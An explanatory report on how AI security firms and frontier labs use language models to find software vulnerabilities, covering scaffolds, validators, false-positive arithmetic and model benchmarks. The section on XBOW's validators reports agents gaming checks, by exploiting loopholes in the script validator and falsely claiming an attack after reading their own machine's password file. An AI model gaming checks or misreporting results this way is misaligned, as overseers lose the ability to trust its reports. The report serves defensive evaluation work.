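# How specialised AI security firms compete with frontier labs, and how their capability claims are checked

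## What finding software flaws with AI involves, and who does it

AI vulnerability discovery is the use of language models to search software for vulnerabilities, which are flaws that an attacker could use to make a program do something it should not allow, such as hand over private data or run the attacker's commands. People have searched for these flaws by hand for decades, with help from fuzzers, which are programs that feed software millions of random inputs and detect crashes. Language models now do a growing part of the work because they can read source code and reason about what it does.

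Two kinds of company sell AI-based flaw finding. Frontier labs, in this report mainly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, train the most capable general AI models and offer security products built on them. Specialised firms such as AISLE and XBOW focus mainly on security and build largely on models trained by others, often the frontier labs. Both publish impressive numbers, but their meaning depends on what happens to a flaw between when someone first suspects it and when someone fixes it.

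### One flaw, from code to fix

OpenSSL, a library of ready-made code that other programs include, encrypts a large share of internet traffic. Until January 2026, several of its versions contained a buffer overflow, one of the oldest kinds of vulnerability. A buffer is a stretch of memory that a program sets aside for a piece of data. If the program copies in more than fits, the excess overwrites the adjacent memory. The flaw was in OpenSSL's code for an encrypted message format called CMS. Each message carries a starting value for the cipher, and *CVE-2025-15467* (2026), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, describes how OpenSSL copied that value into a fixed-size buffer without checking its length. If the buffer held 16 bytes and the value was 200 bytes long, for example, 184 bytes chosen by the message's sender would overwrite adjacent memory.

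At this stage the flaw was a zero-day, meaning that the software's makers did not know of it and no fix existed. AISLE found it with a system that its *OpenSSL Stack Overflow* calls autonomous. Such a system consists of a model and a scaffold, the software around the model that chooses what it reads, gives it tools and filters its answers. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe the quite simple scaffold they use at Anthropic. It starts the program being tested in an isolated container and has the model rate each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it is to contain an interesting bug. Separate copies of the model then work through the files, starting with the highest-rated, each with a one-paragraph request to find a vulnerability.

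A suspected flaw needs to be checked before anyone reports it. Checking for a memory error takes little effort: the program is run on the crafted input with AddressSanitizer, a tool that raises an alarm when a program touches memory it should not. A check that runs code instead of relying on a model's opinion is called a validator. Carlini and colleagues sent the makers of the Firefox browser 112 bugs found with the earlier model Claude Opus 4.6, and they credit AddressSanitizer for all of them turning out to be real. Validators are harder to build for flaws that don't cause a crash, such as a login page that admits the wrong person.

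On 14 December 2025 Stanislav Fort, one of AISLE's founders, reported the overflow to OpenSSL, according to the advisory in the oss-sec mailing list archives. OpenSSL's maintainers, the people responsible for the project, then had to decide whether the flaw was real. In *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025), Daniel Stenberg, founder of the data-transfer program curl, describes how his team makes such decisions. Seven experienced maintainers examined three or four private reports a week. They dismissed most quickly, moved some to the public bug tracker as ordinary bugs, and accepted a small fraction as vulnerabilities. For those, the team and the reporter worked out together what triggers the flaw, how bad it is and what a first patch should look like.

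An accepted flaw gets a public identifier called a CVE. OpenSSL and curl are both authorised to assign their own CVEs, so a CVE in either project means that its maintainers accepted the flaw. OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-15467* (2026) shows that OpenSSL reserved that number on 6 January 2026. The project released fixed versions and a public advisory on 27 January, 44 days after the flaw was reported. The official record, MITRE's *CVE-2025-15467* (2026), lists Fort as the reporter and Igor Ustinov as the fix's developer.

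The description was still incomplete. On 10 February, Jan Lübbe of Pengutronix reported that a related message type led to the same overflow, and a message dated 25 February in the archive of Openwall (2026) includes this addition. Publication also does not protect anyone who has not installed the new version.

People who report flaws have traditionally kept them private until a fix is out, so that attackers can't exploit them first. The volume of AI-assisted reports is weakening that custom. Since 26 October 2026, curl has asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, attributes the change entirely to an "avalanche" of reports that had pushed the maintainers to their limit.

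Rating a flaw's severity takes judgement. OpenSSL rated the overflow High. Databases often add a CVSS score, a number from 0 to 10 calculated from answers about how an attacker reaches the flaw and what damage follows. OSV's *CVE-2025-15467* (2026) gives 8.8, assuming that the victim must do something, such as open a file. If the victim doesn't have to do anything, the formula gives 9.8. Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* lists a 9.8 among AISLE's OpenSSL findings, apparently for this flaw. The curl project, whose security team considers CVSS broken, publishes no CVSS scores and instead rates flaws Low, Medium, High or Critical.

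### Precision, recall and false positives

A false positive is a report of a flaw that does not exist. Precision is the share of a system's reports that describe real flaws, and recall is the share of the code's real flaws that the system finds. Suppose some code contains 80 flaws and a system produces 100 reports, each about a different place in the code. The invented figures below show what happens when a filter discards the 60 reports that look weakest.

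| | All 100 reports | The 40 left after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Real flaws reported | 40 | 32 |
| False positives | 60 | 8 |
| Real flaws missed | 40 | 48 |
| Precision | 40% | 80% |
| Recall | 50% | 40% |

The filter doubles the share of reported flaws that are real, but it also removes eight real ones. A volunteer maintainer with little time would probably still prefer the shorter list, while a bank with many analysts might want the longer one so that it doesn't miss those eight.

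Nobody knows how many flaws real software contains, so nobody can state a system's recall on OpenSSL or curl. Precision can be measured, but the result depends on who judges the reports and which reports they judge. By 2 November 2026, for example, Anthropic's public dashboard showed 37,966 candidates from the company's models (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or hypothesis before triage, the review that sorts real and serious findings from wrong or trivial ones. Outside security firms working with Anthropic had reviewed 6,376 of the candidates and confirmed 6,009, or 94.2 percent.

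That figure is high, but it covers only the sixth of the candidates that somebody has reviewed. It does not carry over to the other 31,590, because Anthropic sends the findings that look most severe to human reviewers first. The confirmed total also includes flaws that others had already reported and flaws that maintainers are unlikely to fix. Anthropic calls the number of patches a more reliable measure, though a slow one. The confirmation rate, which is the share of reported vulnerabilities that maintainers accept as vulnerabilities, is a separate measure and can be much lower.

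Relative figures are even harder to use. When OpenAI released its code-scanning agent, Codex Security, as a research preview, it said the agent's false positive rate had fallen by more than half during testing. That could mean a fall from 80 percent to 35 percent, or from 10 percent to 4 percent.

### Discovery and exploitation

An exploit is a working attack that uses a vulnerability. Turning the OpenSSL overflow into an exploit takes a good deal of engineering. Causing a crash is easy, but to take over the machine, the attacker must make the spilled bytes overwrite the return address, which determines where the processor continues when the current function ends. Modern systems make this difficult. Compilers can put a secret value in front of the return address so that the program stops if the value changes, and operating systems shuffle the layout of memory so that the attacker does not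 know which address to use. Whether the overflow allows a takeover therefore depends on how the program was built and where it runs.

A flaw in curl that became public in October 2026 shows the same gap. Under certain conditions, curl kept using memory it had already released. A malicious server could trigger the error, but the demonstrated takeover worked only under strict conditions, according to The Hacker News' *curl Patches HTTP/2 Upload Flaw After PoC Demonstrates Client-Side Code Execution* (2026). Stenberg (2026), in *A UAF turned RCE*, still ranks the flaw among the worst curl vulnerabilities in a long time.

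AI models can be good at finding flaws but bad at exploiting them. The clearest evidence is an experiment on Firefox by Carlini and colleagues, who asked Claude Opus 4.6 to write exploits for vulnerabilities it had found in the browser's JavaScript engine. It succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. In a repeat of the experiment, its successor, Claude Mythos Preview, produced 181 working exploits and gained partial control in 29 further cases. Both models started from flaws that Opus 4.6 had already found, so the difference lies entirely in exploitation. Yet Mythos Preview found a memory flaw in software that keeps cloud customers' virtual machines apart and could not turn it into a working attack.

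Much of the dispute between AISLE and Anthropic is about this distinction. Fort divides the work into scanning a codebase, detecting a flaw, triage, patching and, optionally, building an exploit, and objects that Anthropic's announcement treats these as one ability. He thinks most defenders need reliable discovery, triage and patches far more often than a finished attack. That is a fair point, but an exploit also helps defenders by showing whether a flaw is dangerous and which one to fix first. Evidence about one stage does not transfer to another. A small model that recognises an overflow may be unable to exploit it, and an impressive exploit does not show that its author would find more flaws in the next project.

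### The companies

AISLE was founded in 2024 and is based in Prague, according to Evertiq's *Cohere to acquire AISLE to advance cyber-resilient sovereign AI* (2026). Its system finds flaws in source code and proposes fixes. On 13 November 2026 Cohere, a Canadian company that trains its own language models, announced that it had completed its purchase of AISLE, and that Fort would join its model research and lead its work on AI security.

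XBOW's AI agents attack running web applications from outside, as a hired penetration tester would, and in 2025 they topped the US ranking of HackerOne, a platform for vulnerability reports. ZeroPath scans source code with language models. *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (Fort, 2026) mentions that curl's maintainers have used it alongside the labs' tools. Semgrep became known for a scanner that matches code against written rules, and has since added AI. Forrester's *OpenAI’s Daybreak Promises To Improve AppSec But Introduces A New Pricing Model* includes it among OpenAI's partners. Praetorian is an older kind of security company, whose staff test clients' defences by attacking them.

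Specialised AI security firms can rent a lab's model or run an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and use on their own hardware. AISLE has used a range of models, including Anthropic's.

Anthropic makes Claude Mythos, a line of general models that are unusually strong at security. It first gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing. The company also sells a code scanner, described in Anthropic's *Claude Security*, and offers free scans to open-source projects through OSS Scanner.

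OpenAI's Codex Security was first called Aardvark. By late November 2026, OpenAI's *Frontier intelligence for cybersecurity* described it as a command-line tool and developer kit, part of the wider Daybreak programme. Approved customers get one of two levels of access. Daybreak Blue provides general models for code review and repair. Daybreak Red requires extra verification and provides specialised models for authorised work such as exploit development.

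In 2024, Google introduced Big Sleep, an AI agent from its AI lab Google DeepMind and its vulnerability research team Project Zero.

### Chronology, mid-2025 to December 2026

- Mid-2025: AISLE began running its system on live software, by Fort's account.
- October 2025: OpenAI unveiled Aardvark in a private test, as The Hacker News (2026) recalls.
- 27 January 2026: OpenSSL published a security release with twelve flaws; AISLE claims to have found all of them.
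- 6 March 2026: Aardvark became Codex Security, according to an update in OpenAI's *Introducing Aardvark*.
- 7 April 2026: Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing.
- May 2026: OpenAI launched Daybreak, with three levels of model access, which Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s Daybreak uses Codex Security to identify risky attack paths* describes. On 11 May Stenberg published the result of a Mythos scan of curl.
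- 2 June 2026: Anthropic planned to admit many more organisations to Glasswing, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported.
- 22 June 2026: OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) introduced the full version of GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model for security work.
- 24 June 2026: AISLE (2026) reported its share of a record 18 CVEs in a single curl release.
- August 2026: Anthropic offered Mythos 5 to more defenders and set aside $35 million in usage credits for open-source security, as Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* sets out.
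- 2 September 2026: Fort published a comparison of AISLE's curl findings with those of OpenAI and Anthropic.
- 8 October 2026: Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) opened OSS Scanner.
- 14 October 2026: curl published AISLE's audit. Stenberg (2026), in *A curl audit by Aisle*, put the firm's total at 35 curl CVEs.
- 13 November 2026: Cohere completed its purchase of AISLE.

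### What a buyer or regulator would ask

Who finds more? A count means little without the code searched, the time spent and the number of wrong reports along the way.

Carlini and colleagues say the run that found their most serious flaw in the operating system OpenBSD cost under $50. But it was one of about a thousand runs that together cost just under $20,000, and nobody could have known beforehand which one would find the flaw. People then have to review what the runs find.

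Claims about these capabilities are hard to check from outside the companies. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, maintainers had patched fewer than 1 percent of the potential vulnerabilities it had found, so the company could describe only a few. For some of the others, it published cryptographic hashes, which act as fingerprints of documents. These let readers confirm later that Anthropic already held a given document in April, but not that the flaw it describes is real.

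## How specialised firms build discovery systems around existing models

A firm that rents its models still has to build the software that decides which code a model reads, checks the model's findings and drafts a fix. Anthropic has built such software too. Fort lists the parts of Anthropic's scaffold, including the isolated container, the ranking of files, AddressSanitizer and the final check, and calls it very close to what AISLE and others had already built.

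The clearest difference is the choice of model. Carlini and colleagues used Mythos Preview both to search for flaws and to review the resulting reports. According to The Next Web, AISLE picks a model for each task, either one of its own security models or one the customer already uses. AISLE keeps the code of its commercial system private, so outsiders can't check much of its account. *OpenAnt* (Korda and Evron, 2026) describes a comparable open-source system from the security firm Knostic in far more detail.

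### Choosing what to read

OpenAnt narrows a whole repository to a short list of places to look. OpenSSL, for example, contains 15,232 functions by Korda and Evron's count. OpenAnt records which functions call which others, marks the ones that accept data from outside, and follows the calls from there. It discards the functions that outside data cannot reach, which leaves 390. Claude Sonnet, a mid-priced model, then examines each of these and keeps the 49 that look exposed to an attacker. OpenAnt sends only those 49 to the more expensive Claude Opus.

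Anthropic instead relies on the model's judgement to score files. A file that only defines constants gets a 1, while one that parses raw data from the internet or handles logins gets a 5. Giving each copy of the model its own file also stops hundreds of copies from reporting the same bug. AISLE says its Snapshot product, which runs on the customer's own machines, first builds a threat model (a description of who might attack and how) and then identifies targets.

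If this stage discards a file that contains a flaw, later stages can't find that flaw. PentesterLab (2026) recounts a test by Eddie Zhang that used an unpublished flaw in phpIPAM, a program for managing network addresses. An autonomous agent called Strix missed it after almost 12 hours and 60 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Frontier models found it only some of the time. A local model found it every time, because a much simpler scaffold led it through the repository file by file. The test shows how a strong model can miss a flaw by looking elsewhere, but a single flaw doesn't show that reading every file is the better policy. AISLE's free nano-analyzer also reads every file.

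### Detection

The detector receives the chosen code with some context and produces a claim about where the flaw is, what triggers it and what damage follows. OpenAnt supplies each function together with the functions it calls, up to three levels deep, and prompts the model to identify what the code does, where the input comes from and what risk could arise. Anthropic's agent has more freedom and can run the program, attach a debugger and test suspected flaws.

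Snapshot adds fuzzing. A model writes some sample inputs and a harness, a small program that feeds data into the code under test. A conventional fuzzer then runs the tests. This division of labour is sensible because running a fuzzer costs far less than asking a model about every possible input.

Detectors miss some flaws by design. OpenAnt looks for outside data that reaches a dangerous operation without a proper check, so Korda and Evron exclude from its scope missing resource limits, forgotten clean-up steps and many errors in handling network protocols. Detectors also miss some flaws by chance, since the same model can find a flaw in one run and miss it in the next.

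Detectors also raise false alarms. Several of the small models that Fort tested on a FreeBSD flaw still reported it after the code had been fixed. False alarms are more than a minor nuisance because flaws are uncommon.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose 1 function in 1,000 is flawed, and a detector catches every flawed function but also wrongly flags 5 percent of the sound ones. The detector sounds accurate. To see how many of its alarms are real, let F stand for "the function is flawed" and A for "the detector raises an alarm". Alarms come from two groups. Flawed functions that trigger an alarm make up P(A|F) × P(F) of all functions, where P(A|F) is the probability of an alarm given a flaw. Sound functions that trigger one make up P(A|not F) × P(not F). Dividing the first quantity by the sum of both gives Bayes' rule:

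P(F|A) = P(A|F) × P(F) / [P(A|F) × P(F) + P(A|not F) × P(not F)]

With the numbers above, this is (1 × 0.001) / (1 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.999), or about 0.02, so only about 2 percent of the alarms are real.

In *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives*, an August 2025 conference talk about XBOW's system, Dolan-Gavitt makes the same argument using a medical test. If a test is 99 percent accurate and 1 person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1 percent chance of being ill.

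Further filters greatly reduce false alarms. The table shows the results of running 100,000 functions through the same detector and then through two filters, each of which keeps 90 percent of the real flaws and 5 percent of the false alarms.

| Stage | Flawed functions left | Sound functions left | Share flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All code | 100 | 99,900 | 0.1% |
| After detection | 100 | 4,995 | 2% |
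| After one filter | 90 | 250 | 26% |
| After two filters | 81 | 12 | 87% |

The figure in the last row is correct only if the two filters make unrelated mistakes. If both filters use the same model with similar instructions, a false alarm that passes the first will often pass the second, and the actual share will be lower.

Choosing the right code to check helps for the same reason. At 1 flaw per 1,000 functions, OpenSSL would have about 15 flawed functions. Even if OpenAnt's selection dropped ten of them, the 49 functions it kept would include the other five. The 5 percent error rate would produce about two false alarms, so roughly 70 percent of alarms would be real.

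The phrase "false positive rate" can mean either the share of sound code that a tool flags or the share of its reports that are wrong. The Next Web reports that AISLE claims a rate under 5 percent for Snapshot. AISLE presumably means that under 5 percent of Snapshot's reports are wrong, which would be a strong result. If Snapshot instead flagged 5 percent of sound functions, it would match the nearly useless detector described above.

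### Triage

Triage narrows a long list of possible bugs and, ideally, rates the severity of those that remain. In Anthropic's scaffold, a fresh copy of the model receives each report and must confirm that it is "real and interesting". The "interesting" requirement removes real bugs that would affect only one user in a million.

OpenAnt triages findings by having the model simulate an attack. The model must plan the attack as a remote outsider who has a browser but no administrator password or access to the server. It must try several routes before it dismisses a finding, and the attack must harm somebody other than the attacker. These rules remove many implausible reports, but they can also remove real ones. If the model applies the browser rule literally, it might dismiss the OpenSSL overflow, which an attacker triggers with a malformed encrypted message.

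Models are also unreliable judges of severity, although the evidence varies. Carlini and colleagues report that expert contractors agreed exactly with Claude's rating in 89 percent of 198 reports. Echo, which sells hardened software, tested 55 findings that three models had rated High or Critical. *Three AI Models Scanned the Same Code. Their Bug Lists Barely Overlapped* (Smith, 2026) reports that 31 kept a severe rating, 11 worked but did much less damage, and 13 did not work. Anthropic's contractors saw reports that had already passed the company's filters, which probably accounts for part of the difference between the two results.

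### XBOW's validators

XBOW doesn't let a model decide whether its own finding is real. Dolan-Gavitt says simply asking a model produces very high false positive rates, and letting it run commands doesn't fix this. In one case, an agent made a quoting mistake in a command, read the password file on its own machine and reported a successful attack on the target.

XBOW instead asks the agent for evidence, which ordinary code then checks. The most robust check uses a canary, a long random string that XBOW plants where an attacker should never be able to look, such as a protected file, a database or an administrator's page. If the agent returns the string, it must have got in, because the string is too long to guess.

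Some checks need no access to the target. For cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a script to run in another person's browser on a trusted site, the agent supplies a web address, and the validator opens it in a real browser and checks that a message box appears on the right site. For SQL injection, in which text typed by a user becomes part of a database command, the agent supplies two requests, one telling the database to wait one second and the other five. XBOW's code replays both and measures the difference in response times.

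Designing a validator involves a trade-off between false positives and missed flaws. To check whether an attacker can read any file on a server, XBOW could accept a request that returns one well-known file, but that lets more false positives through. Requiring a script that can return any file the validator specifies is stricter, but it rejects more real flaws.

Agents also find loopholes in these checks. XBOW's script check originally accepted web addresses that themselves contained the script, so an agent could trigger the message box without attacking the site. Another version accepted text printed to the browser's log as proof, and an agent exploited that too.

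Validators let XBOW search at scale. It planted canaries in web applications from Docker Hub, a public collection of ready-to-run software, and attacked each application 100 times for each of several kinds of flaw. By the time of the talk, it had reported 174 vulnerabilities and had about 650 more issues waiting. The hardest part to automate was finding maintainers and sending them reports.

Validators leave three gaps:

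- **Intended behaviour.** Many programs for home storage devices let users read any file on purpose. An agent that retrieves a canary from one has found a feature.
- **Flaws in business rules.** A shop that accepts a negative quantity and pays the customer has a serious flaw, but no general-purpose check knows the shop's rules. Canaries mainly reveal flaws that expose information, so they don't help much when an attacker changes or deletes something.
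- **Missing access checks.** If changing the number in a web address from 1001 to 1002 shows another customer's invoice, the program has what security people call an IDOR (insecure direct object reference). Software can't easily tell whether the first customer was allowed to see the second invoice.

Planting canaries in places chosen for a particular application can narrow the last two gaps. XBOW used this method to find a way around the access rules of Redmine, a project management program. But the method takes manual work for each target.

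Without a validator, a firm depends on the model's reading of the code. Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* reports that, in a test on insecure direct object references (IDORs), 80 percent of the flaws Mythos flagged were real, but it found only 13.9 percent of the flaws. Claude Opus 5 found 38.2 percent. Semgrep sells its own scanner, so it benefits when models look weak on their own.

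In OpenAnt's container tests, a model writes both the attack and the script that decides whether the attack succeeded. Running a test gives better evidence than a model's opinion, but a badly written script could confirm a flaw that isn't there. XBOW avoids this by keeping the checking code separate from the agent. Dolan-Gavitt acknowledged that models might eventually be able to check their own work, but XBOW's later tests of Mythos suggest they could not fully do so by May 2026. The firm found Mythos extremely powerful for auditing source code but less so for validating exploits, according to Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026).

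### Patching

In the last stage, the system writes a patch for a confirmed flaw. A good patch stops the attack, closes other routes to the same flaw and preserves the program's normal behaviour. The system can check the first by rerunning the exploit and the last by running the project's existing tests. The second is harder to check, because a patch may block the exploit's exact input but leave a close variant open.

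Maintainers also have to accept the patch. According to Anthropic's figures in Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*, maintainers of open-source projects had received 1,596 reports by 22 May 2026, and 97 fixes had reached the official code. A firm that sends a tested patch with its report saves maintainers some work, but they still have to read the patch.

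### HoF-Bench: how far cheap models get

If a discovery system's results depend largely on what is built around the model, cheap models should do well inside a good system. AISLE's researchers tested this in July 2026. *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) measured rediscovery, which is whether a scanner can find a flaw that somebody has already found. The researchers took 95 CVEs from AISLE's public list of its own finds, in eight repositories that included OpenSSL, curl, the encryption library GnuTLS and the medical records program OpenEMR. They froze each repository at a version that still contained the flaws.

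The scanner was deliberately minimal and based on nano-analyzer. For each CVE, it received one to seven files, including the one with the flaw, but no description of the flaw. In half the runs, a model first wrote a short briefing on what the code does and where outside data enters. The detector could then report up to five findings, which went through three rounds of review and a final decision.

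A larger model, GPT-5.6 terra, judged the surviving findings with the detector's identity hidden. It gave credit only if a finding's code path, cause, attack condition and impact all matched the CVE's, so a different flaw in the right file did not count.

Ten inexpensive models each made four passes over all 95 CVEs with the briefing and four without, for 7,600 runs in total. The table shows how many CVEs each model found at least once in four passes, and its price per million input tokens.

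| Model | Open-weight | Input price | Found with briefing | Found without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 luna | no | $1.00 | 65 | 65 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | yes | $0.09 | 62 | 56 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | no | $0.75 | 58 | 57 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | no | $1.50 | 56 | 53 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | yes | $0.04 | 52 | 48 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | yes | $0.14 | 50 | 49 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | no | $0.30 | 47 | 42 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | no | $0.20 | 46 | 47 |
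| GPT-OSS 20B | yes | $0.03 | 40 | 40 |
| Mistral Small 4 | yes | $0.15 | 38 | 36 |

A model's price was a poor guide to its performance. DeepSeek V4 Flash came within three CVEs of the best model at less than a tenth of that model's input price, and the most expensive model came fourth.

Running the scanner repeatedly helped more than either of the additions to it. Going from one pass to four added roughly 12 to 20 CVEs per model. The briefing raised total successes, counted over all models and CVEs, only from 493 to 514, and it also produced more findings to review. Three rounds of review with a final decision gave 1,007 successes with and without the briefing combined, compared with 974 for a single round.

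The extra review also rejected some correct findings. Simecek and colleagues rechecked 645 findings that the full review had rejected but a lighter one would have kept, and the judge matched 70 of them to the CVE in question.

The language of the code made a large difference:

| Language | CVEs | Found by the median model | Found by the best model | Missed by all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JavaScript | 24 | 81% | 100% | 0 |
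| PHP | 26 | 63% | 73% | 2 |
| C | 45 | 31% | 62% | 9 |

These figures are for four passes with the briefing. C was still the hardest language among flaws of the same broad kind, such as missing permission checks. The researchers suggest that in web applications the file itself usually shows where untrusted data enters, whereas a flaw in C may depend on values that build up over many function calls elsewhere. OpenSSL, curl and GnuTLS are all written in C, so cheap models are weakest on the infrastructure code AISLE is best known for analysing.

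### Why a mixed team of models finds more

Four passes with GPT-5.6 luna found 65 CVEs for $128. Twelve passes split across three cheaper models found 70 for $66, about half the cost.

Splitting runs between two models can find more flaws than giving every run to one model, because each may find flaws the other misses. Suppose a program has two flaws. Model X finds flaw 1 in half of its runs and never finds flaw 2, and model Y does the reverse. Four runs of X have a 94 percent chance (1 − 0.5⁴) of finding flaw 1 and no chance of finding flaw 2, so the expected number of flaws found is 0.94. More runs of X would bring that number closer to 1 but never above it. Two runs of each model have a 75 percent chance of finding each flaw, which raises the expected number to 1.5.

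The HoF-Bench data fit this pattern, since repeated passes by one model resembled each other more than independent draws would. One pass from each of the four leading models found 68 CVEs on average, compared with 65 for four passes by luna. The gain is modest, and the researchers call the analysis exploratory because they picked the four leaders after seeing the scores. Much of the saving in the $66 result comes from the lower price of each pass, which makes twelve passes affordable.

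### What HoF-Bench leaves open

Every author worked for or was affiliated with AISLE, and AISLE's own system had found every flaw in the set. The benchmark therefore excludes flaws that AI systems of this kind always miss, so the result of 65 out of 95 does not measure the share of all OpenSSL flaws that a cheap model would catch.

HoF-Bench also specified which files the scanners should read, so it didn't test the first stage of the pipeline. In real use, a firm also pays to scan files without flaws. At HoF-Bench's rates, scanning a repository with 1,000 groups of files of similar size would cost about $1,350 for four luna passes or $700 for the twelve mixed passes. Neither sum is large, but the number of false alarms would grow too. HoF-Bench measures only recall, and nobody checked whether the findings that matched no CVE were real. The models produced three to four findings for each CVE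 they rediscovered, but every task contained a known flaw. The base-rate problem would make that ratio much worse on ordinary code, where most files contain no flaws.

No frontier model was tested as a detector. The $128 in the comparison paid for the strongest of ten cheap models, so the result does not show that a cheap mixture matches or beats Mythos. All ten models ran in one scaffold, and no human audited the judge's decisions. The judge and five of the ten detectors come from OpenAI, so the judge may favour reports written in a familiar style. AISLE has released the data and raw results, so outsiders can check the judge's decisions.

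Some of the models may have been trained on the answers, since all 95 CVEs are public and Simecek and colleagues say they cannot rule out that descriptions or fixes were in the training data. This could raise scores considerably. Korda and Evron cite an analysis of programming benchmarks in which models passed up to 4.9 times as often on leaked problems as on others. However, OpenAI released both GPT-OSS models in August 2025, when AISLE had only recently begun scanning live software, so nearly all of the fixes came too late to be in their training data. The two models still found 52 and 40 of the CVEs. Memorisation can't explain those scores, though it may have helped newer models such as luna.

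A cleaner design uses only flaws that became public after the models' training ended. *Will It Mythos?* (I've done some things, 2026), a blog post, does this, but only nine flaws met its conditions in May 2026. Anthropic moved its main tests to zero-days, which no model can have memorised.

### Echo's comparison of three models

Echo's study, published in November 2026, ran three strong models on the same three open-source projects with the same scaffold. The models were Claude Mythos 5.1, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the open-weight GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai. Together they raised 446 potential findings. After Echo removed duplicates, unreachable code, documented behaviour and false positives, 121 distinct issues remained. Of these, 100 were found by only one model, 20 by two and one by all three, according to IT Business Net's *Three Leading AI Models Hunted the Same Code for Vulnerabilities*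 (2026).

More of Mythos's findings passed validation than Sol's or GLM-5.3's, but Sol came first on one of the projects, and GLM-5.3 found validated issues that the other two missed. The runs cost about $303 for Mythos, $30 for Sol and $22 for GLM-5.3, so adding the two cheaper models to a Mythos scan would raise the model bill by only 17 percent.

Echo sells Echo Frontier, which runs several frontier models to look for unknown flaws, so a study showing that one model is not enough is good advertising for it. The projects tested are anonymous while disclosure is under way, so outsiders cannot repeat the test yet. Mitchell (2026), in *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws*, describes them as two Java libraries and a JavaScript package.

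A more serious weakness is that each model ran only once per project, so the study can't separate differences between models from differences between runs. Running one model three times would give almost exactly Echo's result if each run had a 17 percent chance of finding any given issue. Of 121 issues found at least once, about 99 would turn up in one run, 20 in two and one in all three. The models probably do differ, but the study lacks a control, such as running Mythos three times and counting the overlap.

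Echo tried to exploit only the 55 issues that the models had rated High or Critical, so not all 121 are confirmed flaws. Wrong findings tend to differ from model to model, so any among the other 66 make the overlap between models look smaller. GLM-5.3, one of the three models compared, also wrote the exploits that Echo used to test all three models' findings.

### Who benefits from mixing

Together, the two studies suggest an advantage for firms that can use any model. HoF-Bench suggests that a mixture of models finds more flaws per dollar. Echo's figures suggest that cheaper models can find flaws that even an expensive frontier model misses, either because the models differ or because any further run helps. Anthropic's scaffold, as Carlini and colleagues describe it, runs only on Claude. AISLE's *How Specialised AI Systems Beat Frontier Models at Cybersecurity* concludes that a customer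 who relies on one model will miss the flaws that model misses.

Researchers with less commercial interest have found similar patterns. *No single AI model wins at vulnerability detection* (The News International, 2026) reports that researchers at the University of the Aegean and the European Commission compared 11 models and found none that was reliably best across different types of code. In a post published by APNIC (2026), the internet registry for the Asia-Pacific region, an independent researcher describes finding zero-days using one workflow with several models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and the open-weight GLM 5.1.

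Varied results between runs can be useful in a search for flaws, because each new line of attack is another chance to find one. A developer who wants the same answer every time would call this variation a defect. PentesterLab makes this point about a test in which the security company Aikido ran ten models three times each on 32 recently disclosed flaws.

Labs, large security companies and customers with enough engineers can also combine models. A lab can use its own large and small models, although models from the same family may share blind spots. Unit 42's *The Frontier AI Vulnerability Burst* describes NOVA, a system that Palo Alto Networks built on several frontier models.

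The work of checking results limits how many models are worth combining. Each added model raises its own false alarms, which overlap with those of the other models as little as its discoveries do. Where a validator can test the findings, another cheap model adds discoveries at almost no extra cost. No such test exists for access checks and business rules, so every additional model means more reports for a person to read.

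## Whether cheap models can find what Claude Mythos found

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. Within two days, AISLE published a test in which small, cheap models recognised one of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. If cheap models can do the same work, Anthropic's decision to restrict Mythos protects little, and a specialised firm loses little by not having it. Later tests seem to contradict each other, largely because the models were given very different amounts of code.

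### The two flaws

Most of the tests used the same two flaws, which the maintainers have since fixed. One was in the FreeBSD code that checks who is asking for shared files over a network. FreeBSD is an operating system common in servers and storage devices. The flaw was a buffer overflow, like the one in OpenSSL. The function set aside 128 bytes, filled 32 of them with a header and copied the sender's credential into the other 96 without checking that it fit. The flaw was 17 years old, but a few neighbouring lines contain almost everything a reader needs to spot it.

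The other flaw, in OpenBSD, was 27 years old and much harder to see. When data gets lost on a network, the receiving computer reports which ranges of bytes arrived. OpenBSD checked the end of each reported range but not the start. This is usually harmless, but a start value far outside the expected range makes a comparison between two numbers wrap around, as an old car's odometer does, and give the wrong answer. The code then writes through an empty pointer and the machine crashes. A full explanation therefore covers the missing check, the wraparound and the empty pointer.

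Carlini and colleagues ran Mythos in their usual scaffold, with the whole project and one file to focus on. They did not single out the function or give Mythos a hint.

### AISLE's test on isolated functions

Fort gave eight models only the flawed FreeBSD function and told them in the prompt that it handles credentials from the network and that the length comes from the incoming packet. Each model answered once, without tools, and succeeded if it identified the overflow, which all eight did. The smallest, GPT-OSS 20B, uses only 3.6 billion parameters for each token and cost $0.11 per million tokens.

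The OpenBSD flaw was much harder for the models. Fort graded their answers from A+ to F. Only GPT-OSS 120B explained the flaw fully, and Kimi K2, an open-weight model from Moonshot, explained part of it. The other six got grades from B+ to F. The F went to Qwen3 32B, which had rated the FreeBSD flaw critical but called the OpenBSD code robust. Each model answered only once, so a second run could easily have ranked them differently.

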